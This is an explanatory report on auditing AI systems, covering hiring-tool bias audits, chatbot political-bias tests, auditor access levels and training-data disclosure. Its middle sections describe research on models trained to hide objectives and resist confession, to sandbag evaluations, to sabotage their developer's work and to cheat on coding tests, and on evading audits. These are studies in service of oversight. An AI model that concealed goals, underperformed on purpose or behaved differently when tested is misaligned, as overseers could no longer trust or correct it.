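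Which test a vendor ought to pass depends on what happens to people with high scores, so the equation alone can't settle it. Chouldechova mainly considers courts that may give such people stricter penalties, where a false positive can lead to someone losing their freedom. She contrasts this with PCRA, a tool that American federal courts use to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. A high PCRA score may bring help, and the people who lose out are those the tool misses. A vendor selling one score for both purposes would need to report both false positives and false negatives.

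### When a law picks the measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prescribes how to measure bias rather than leaving the choice to vendors. Employers that rely on certain software to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, making the women's impact ratio 0.8.

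The ratio is a version of demographic parity. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the New York law sets no minimum. The quitting tool's ratio would be 0.71, because it lets through 60% of group A and 84% of group B.

Auditors can calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. That makes it practical, but a program that picks applicants at random will also score close to 1. When an employer has too little real data, the law allows "test data", and Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits couldn't reveal anything about the software. About 16% of the 44 audit reports the researchers collected used test data of some kind. Even an audit based on real applicants may pool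 data from many employers, and the employer that publishes it may have contributed little or no data.

Software that scores applicants raises another problem, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which means parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the law's metrics, argues that the median test cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also don't settle whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

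The choice of groups matters just as much. The 44 reports contained 116 audits, and 53% of these had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios appeared when auditors compared groups by race, or by race and sex together, so a law that covered only sex would have made every tool look fine. The actual law leaves out age and disability, and auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

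Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants left the question blank. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

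### The audits nobody published

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers software only if they rely on its output alone, weigh it more than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use the same product and only one of them needs an audit. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

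Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% in the later, larger collection, since that figure includes any audit with at least one low ratio, even one among thirty. But some evidence suggests that employers held back worse results. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That may be sensible for the client, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day and applies only if the city detects the violation.

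The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection.

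The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is weak reassurance because it relies mostly on complaints and most complaints don't reach it. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It may still become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division. Its commissioner is now Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it brought the case against IntelliVision.

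### Political bias in chatbots

An auditor of hiring software can at least count which applicants the software passed, but measuring political bias in a chatbot requires people to write questions and judge the answers. In late 2025, two vendors published bias measurements for which they did both themselves.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and covering only one side. OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

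OpenAI's 0.01% figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand touches on politics, 0.01% of all responses is 10% of the political ones. The announcement does not give the share of responses that are political or the sample size. By the rule of three, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 responses with none biased to support the figure. OpenAI also excluded answers that draw on web searches, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

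The results on the 500 written questions are more useful. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed moderate bias on emotional ones. Angry liberal questions moved them further from neutral than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI published ten sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, which is enough for an outsider to build a similar test but not to repeat OpenAI's. Nobody can check the figure from real conversations without access to those conversations.

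Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) came with the questions, the grader's instructions and the code. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching one topic from opposite political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether both requests in a pair got equally thorough help. On this measure of even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

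The comparison with GPT-5 was not quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt, which it had recently updated with instructions on political even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably change the result and that it could not make every condition equal. The ranking also depends on the measure. In the ranking by how often models acknowledged opposing views, Llama 4 rose from last place to fourth of six, and Gemini dropped from first into the bottom two.

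Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance because most pairs of answers passed. Two graders that each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, the model with the worst score. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

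Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Grading a chatbot's answers is a different task, but a grader with the same weakness could easily overlook a slant to the right. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's paired design, because the grader compares two answers and doesn't have to know where the political centre is. The main advantage of publishing the code is that anyone who distrusts the grader can replace it and rerun the test. Both companies have since released newer models, and the 2025 scores don't apply to those.

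### Asking people instead

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, had 10,007 Americans compare answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, with the models' names removed. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw a leftward lean in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions.

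This does not refute OpenAI's figure of under 0.01%. The study came out five months earlier, so it covered older models, and it asked only political questions. Its judges also applied their own idea of slant, while OpenAI's grader applied the company's. The researchers caution that readers can mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. On an issue where the facts favour one party, a truthful model will look biased. Still, Democrats agreed that the answers leaned their way, and they had little reason to complain about that, so the result is hard to dismiss as partisan. Even if the answers were accurate, perceived slant matters to a company that wants users of all parties to trust its chatbot.

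The researchers also found that a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem noticeably less left-leaning, especially to Republicans. A vendor could add such an instruction before a test and drop it afterwards. Businesses that build their own products on a model can write different instructions, and Anthropic does not require them to follow its standards of even-handedness. Without seeing a business's instructions, a customer who reads that Claude scored 95% cannot know whether the score applies to the product they are using.

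## How much access does an auditor need?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires much more access than asking the model questions and reading its answers, as a customer can. Later experiments support this claim for some audit questions but not for others. In several experiments, auditors gained more from extra queries or computing power than from access to the model's internals.

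### What questions and answers can miss

An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible questions. Suppose somebody has tampered with the hospital assistant's training data so that it gives dangerous advice whenever a question contains a particular sequence of three words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion such sequences, and an auditor trying a thousand every second would need about 32 years to test them all. Even after 300 correct answers to randomly chosen staff questions, the auditor would have learned nothing about a phrase that staff never type. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there is none.

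Auditors who have the model's parameters can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate the gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would alter the output, and follow it towards a failure instead of guessing. This works very well on image recognition, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but less well on text, because a word can't change slightly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on openly available models, then trying the results on the closed ones. This is good evidence for white-box methods, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes benefit from them without the vendor's parameters.

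Retraining a model can reveal what it has been trained to withhold. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but retraining on a small number of new examples can undo almost all of that training. An auditor who can only ask the model questions sees the refusals but can't tell how much protection they would provide if someone stole a copy of the model.

Casper and colleagues also think that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. A thousand even-handed answers wouldn't rule this out. But if the auditor trains a classifier on the model's activations and it can't tell liberal users from conservative ones, the model probably doesn't represent the difference. If so, it can't adapt its answers to it. However, a better classifier might have found the difference.

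Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access does not guarantee a good audit. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI companies' models and would benefit from wider access. Their paper reviews techniques but does not compare auditors who had different access to the same model.

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made such a comparison in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

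The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues taught their model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of them, including that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely out of place, and that they penalise a particular feature in code in the programming language Kotlin. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences. A user might notice out-of-place chocolate in a recipe but would have little reason to connect it with odd Kotlin code.

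In one auditing game, four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send questions and read the replies, did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as a direct test of access.

Four teams are too few to show reliably how much access matters. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. Three teams that each had only a 37% chance of winning would all win about one time in twenty, and a team with a 95% chance would lose equally often. The teams may also have differed in skill. And because the winners had both the parameters and the training data, the result doesn't show which of the two they needed.

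Running the game again with the same people wouldn't help, because they now know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest, in which one team had to pick out models that deliberately did badly on tests. With only ten models and a single team to study, the researchers declined to estimate how often such models would be caught. Several methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming on purpose. They warn that this is weak evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

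### Automated auditors

An AI agent can play the same game many times because it starts each run with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, training-data search and tools for reading the model's internals found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was sticking to its first theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Training-data search and the internal tools were both key to finding the objective, which fits the result with human teams. However, the researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

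*Diff Mining* describes another method, which compares the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after its final training, and picks out the words whose scores have changed. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" were on the list. An auditor needs only grey-box access for this, but needs it for both versions of the model, and a vendor may not want to share the earlier one. The auditor also has to guess what text to run through them. For example, one of the false beliefs was that reward models rate Spanish answers higher if they mention colours, and colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

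The largest comparison of auditing tools gives less support for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as making up citations or quietly favouring one country's interests. They also trained each version not to confess. An automated auditor, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 investigations in all. The auditor could make ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

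With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best sets of tools were all black-box, used a second model to write many varied prompts, and had success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four points on models with the stronger training against confession.

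In one group, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. Using chat alone, the auditor uncovered it in one run out of 16. Adding a tool that breaks activations down into readable features raised this to eight, because the features pointed to AI regulation and the auditor then asked about it. But with each of two black-box tools, the auditor uncovered it in 15 runs.

This doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, for three reasons. First, the best black-box tools began the model's reply for it, made it write the user's side of the conversation, or had it continue raw text, none of which a doctor with a chat window can do. Second, none of the 13 sets included a search of the training data, which had been so useful in Anthropic's game. Third, the auditor often failed to use good evidence. When one model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the internal tool correctly pointed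 to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor might get more out of the same tools.

The results on the best-concealed models are more worrying, with an average success rate of 22.2% and no tool improving on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Even these models may be easier to audit than real ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately gave each a single, narrow behaviour, and a fault that arises by accident may be more diffuse.

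Sometimes an auditor needs more reading time rather than more access. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work without hiding it. An automated auditor held thousands of conversations with the models, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. Those conversations already contained the evidence against the other two saboteurs, but averaging had obscured it.

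### When outputs are enough

Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied three resources an auditor can ask for, namely access, the number of queries and computing power. The auditor in their simulations is a probe, a small neural network that they trained on examples with known answers. They drew curves through the combinations of resources that did equally well, like contour lines on a map. These curves show when one resource can replace another.

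In the first task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers from each. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the predictions. Higher levels added the model's raw score and then its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

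More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where a gap of 1 means the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

A fairness gap is a difference in a system's outputs, so an auditor who has those outputs mainly needs more of them. Suppose a hiring tool passes about half of all applicants. If an auditor tests it on 50 men and 50 women, the measured gap has a standard error of about ten percentage points. With 5,000 of each, the standard error falls to one point. An auditor working under New York's hiring law therefore gains more from a large set of real applicants than from the tool's parameters.

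Outputs can also be enough when the auditor doesn't know which group to look at. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict who would die within a month. They trained one network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home, so it underestimated these women's risk. GPT-6 Astra was given a tool that could run calculations and had to find any group whose predicted risk was anomalous.

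Astra found the right group in all six runs, three in which it could see the network's weights and three in which it could only ask for predictions. On a network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in six runs, in a run where it had the weights. When Astra had the weights but no calculation tool, it found the group in only two of three runs, and both times it put the age limit at 70. In a related task with larger networks, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights without the tool but handled 38,401 with it. Astra needed access to the weights only to correct the bias.

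A short program did nearly as well as Astra. It found the affected group in under a second using predictions alone, although it also put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang point out that they knew what kind of group to look for when they wrote it, whereas Astra had to plan its own search.

These networks are much easier to explore than a language model. The biased one had 11 inputs, most of them yes-or-no facts about the patient, and the auditor could request unlimited predictions. No auditor can cover the questions a doctor might type into a chat window as thoroughly. A limit on queries may also change the result. Liu and Yang cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which an AI auditor with few queries and no calculation tool did worse than one that could read the weights.

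### When outputs are not enough

The second task that Goyal and colleagues set was to detect a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer reports either the model's real response or its response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the answer but looked equally confident.

A probe given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, because a yes or no contains no information about the question that produced it. Neither more queries nor more computing power helped. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. When the probe had access to more than the predictions,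 more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

Those gains bring the average AUROC to about 0.69, so even an auditor who saw every layer would often be wrong. The simulated developer also passed on the substitute's real internal layers. A developer that invented those too would be harder to catch, although inventing a consistent set takes more work than changing a yes to a no. An auditor with a copy of the model could avoid the problem by running the query on it and comparing the results.

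The third task used four real, open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
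| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Adding one internal layer improved the score slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a vendor that shared only the layer nearest the output would have given the auditor most of the benefit. But the results varied by model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral the deeper layers kept improving the score. A regulator that tested only Gemma would probably require too little access.

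The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With all the transcripts and all the layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it normally gives, Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, close to chance. Extra transcripts usually made this problem slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe partly learns to recognise a model that has instructions to lie, which does not help when a model lies for another reason. An auditor rarely knows what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well a probe would do in a real audit.

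The test for political tailoring that Casper and colleagues proposed has the same problem. A classifier trained on the wrong examples can miss a user's politics in the activations, just as it can miss a lie, so a negative result is weaker evidence than it seems.

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial product. The contour charts also show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which inflates the scores just as picking the best of 27 versions does for a leaderboard. A better probe might score higher with the same resources, though. The highest level of access stopped at internal layers, so the results don't show what the parameters or the training data would add. The broad pattern is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from where the relevant information is.

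### Choosing a level of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including the one before it.

The first proposed level of access is for minor updates and low-risk models. It gives evaluators at least 20 working days to query the model. They can read its raw reasoning traces and system prompt, switch off its filters, and test a version that does not refuse harmful requests. The second level is for models with clearly greater abilities, and also lets evaluators see word probabilities and retrain the model on their own data. The third adds activations, gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full reports of the company's internal tests. It is for a model that is a large step beyond its predecessors,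 or for when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

The term "black-box access" covers different amounts of access. Charnock and colleagues use it for their first level, which gives an auditor far more than any customer gets. It also describes what the team that failed in the hidden-objective game had, and what a journalist with a subscription has. An audit report that uses the term should therefore list what the auditors could do.

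In practice, Charnock and colleagues largely agree with Goyal and colleagues, even though they also say that different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutable. They accept that word probabilities can partly make up for a short audit, because an evaluator who has them needs fewer samples to get a precise result. Goyal and colleagues found no number of queries that could replace internal access in detecting a substituted response. Whether a more readily available resource can replace another depends on whether it contains the missing information at all.

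The three levels are meant for testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, and they fit a finished product less well. None of them includes the documents that a hospital assistant searches or the log of what it told doctors. The table below starts from the question an auditor wants to answer. It draws on the experiments above and on lists of techniques from Casper and colleagues and from Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

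| Audit question | Least access that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool pass men and women at different rates? | Outputs for enough applicants |
| Does the assistant drop a warning when a doctor uses a brand name? | Outputs |
| Is the model safe, or does a filter catch its mistakes? | Outputs with the filter off |
| How close was the model to giving a different answer? | Word probabilities |
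| Could someone retrain the model to do what it now refuses? | Permission to retrain it |
| Does a reported answer belong to the question the auditor sent? | Internal layers, or a copy to run |
| Does the model have an aim that it conceals? | Unknown, but parameters and training data have helped |
| Did the assistant search a withdrawn guideline? | The document index and the logs |

Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. The comparison fits the concealed aim but not the withdrawn guideline, because an auditor would look for the guideline in the records.

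Material from outside the model can also improve a test that uses only the model's outputs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real use. This made its conversations much harder to tell from genuine ones, raising their realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so the less realistic test had not been misleading in this case. It could still mislead auditors about a model that behaves better when it notices it is being tested.

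## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on?

An outsider who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular text can read what the vendor has published, look for traces of the text in the model's answers, search the training data if the vendor has released it, or ask a court to order an inspection. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order, but for most commercial models the public can use only the first two.

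### What vendors have to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), each company gives the rough size of its data, names the main public datasets, describes what its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) gathered, and states whether it used its customers' data or text written by other models.

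The form requires little detail. Its middle size range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a vendor ticks the same box for a model trained on two billion tokens as for one trained on nine trillion. A vendor has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A vendor that used ten trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 290 billion tokens, or roughly two million books. For data licensed from rightsholders, the vendor only has to confirm that it has such licences and tick the types of content.

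The rules on web pages are a little stricter. Large vendors must list the top 10% of the internet domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. A novelist whose website isn't in the top 10% can't tell from the list whether it was crawled, and a journalist whose newspaper is listed can't tell which articles the vendor took. Pages that a vendor got from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, count as a public dataset, so their domains don't have to be listed. The Commission encourages vendors to answer rightsholders who ask about unlisted domains, but doesn't require it. It argues that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rule, will not check whether a vendor used a particular work.

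California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. It doesn't require a list of works either. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, applies to systems for use by members of the public, and it doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public. The vendor of an assistant for hospital doctors therefore doesn't seem to have to disclose anything to them, although the company that trained the underlying model may have to.

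xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague and takes the company's trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. That may be a good answer in court, but it also explains why an auditor learns so little from the disclosures. OpenAI's, for example, lists public material,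 data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018.

### What vendors have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for the public summaries of training content that the EU requires from developers of general-purpose AI models. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, and many more summaries then appeared. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but apparently don't.

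The threat of fines has done less to improve what the summaries contain. In its August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that most vendors name Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes new versions periodically, so nobody can look up which pages a vendor had without knowing which one it used. The lab also found no vendor that listed the websites it had crawled, although the form calls for them. On 24 August the AI Office sent vendors its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

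The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Apertus, a Swiss public project, gets A and A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets C and D+. These grades measure how well a vendor filled in the form, so a false answer could get full marks. The scoring also favours vendors with less to declare. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the image company Bria 95% for usefulness, partly because Bria says it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data. Bria's statement may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it without a cryptographic proof or a look at the data.

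In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI developers disclose, training data was also one of the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the newer edition added companies and changed some questions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that data transparency policies often miss their aims because legislators have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

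### Looking for traces in the output

Membership inference is a test of whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) built an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tried it on models that sort items into categories. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where even a person's presence in the data can be private.

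The usual test for a language model uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted a text. The auditor takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that came next, then averages the results. If the model gave every correct word a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 90%, it is 0.11. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text. The auditor needs grey-box access for this test, because a chat window doesn't show the probabilities.

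Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, treat this question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the vendor trained the model without the text, and the auditor rejects it if the model's loss on the text falls below some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and a false positive is a flagged text that the vendor didn't use.

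The false-positive rate matters most when an auditor wants to accuse somebody. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which the vendor used 1,000. A test with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 200 of the articles the vendor used and 450 that it didn't, so most of the accusations are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag only nine.

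The standard tests perform poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried them on models with public training data and found them barely better than guessing in most settings. One reason is that developers train these models on enormous collections and show them most texts only once or a few times, so each text affects the model only slightly. Another is that many texts outside the collection share long phrases with texts inside it.

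Some earlier results looked much better because researchers compared old articles with articles published after the model's training ended. A test can tell these apart just because the newer ones mention newer events. Zhang and colleagues report that current tests become largely ineffective once researchers remove such differences.

A stronger method is to train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and see which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes and colleagues (2025) did this at unusual scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The method did better than guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Their largest models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. An outsider could hardly repeat this on a commercial model, because it requires similar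 training data and a great deal of computing power.

### Why a low loss is not proof

Zhang and colleagues think that better tests won't solve the problem. To know the false-positive rate for a given text, an auditor would have to know how the model would behave if the vendor had left that text out of the training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it many times. Outsiders don't have the rest of the training data or the exact recipe, and they couldn't afford the training if they did.

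Testing the model on other texts doesn't establish the false-positive rate for a particular text. Suppose that, of all the models the vendor might have trained without a certain poem, half would predict it easily by chance. A test that flags easily predicted texts as training data then has a true false-positive rate of 50% for that poem. But the auditor has only one model. If that model predicts every other unseen poem poorly, the auditor will measure a false-positive rate of zero.

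The auditor could instead compare texts published just before the model's training cutoff with texts published just after it, because the two sets are likely to be similar. This helps only with texts from the last few weeks before the cutoff, and the vendor may have copied the website in question a year earlier. The official cutoff may also be wrong, since some vendors add newer material later.

Another proposal is to compare how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts. If it predicts the published version much better, proponents infer that it must have trained on that version. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical counterexample in which J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would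 have trained on encyclopedias, reviews and fan pages that mention him. The vendor may have trained on what people wrote about a book after it was published, rather than on the book itself.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had raised a similar problem. It found that tests often flag items that closely resemble training items but were not in the training data. If an auditor relied on such a test in court, the vendor could show the jury the test wrongly flagging some of these items.

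The argument is convincing about proof, but auditors don't always need proof. A weak test might still help an auditor decide which dataset to ask about. Sometimes it doesn't matter which copy of a text the model read. Dosing advice that doctors have dropped is just as dangerous if the model learned it from a blog that quoted the old guideline. A hospital worried that its assistant has learned such advice can switch off the document search and ask the assistant about the dose.

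### Planted markers

The owner of a text can calculate the false-positive rate by preparing in advance. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later, it draws 999 other nine-digit numbers at random and compares the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model was not trained on the article, the real number is like any other and has a 1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. In general, if the model was not trained on the text, the chance that the real number is among the lowest *k* of *N* candidates is at most *k*/*N*, regardless of how else the vendor trained the model.

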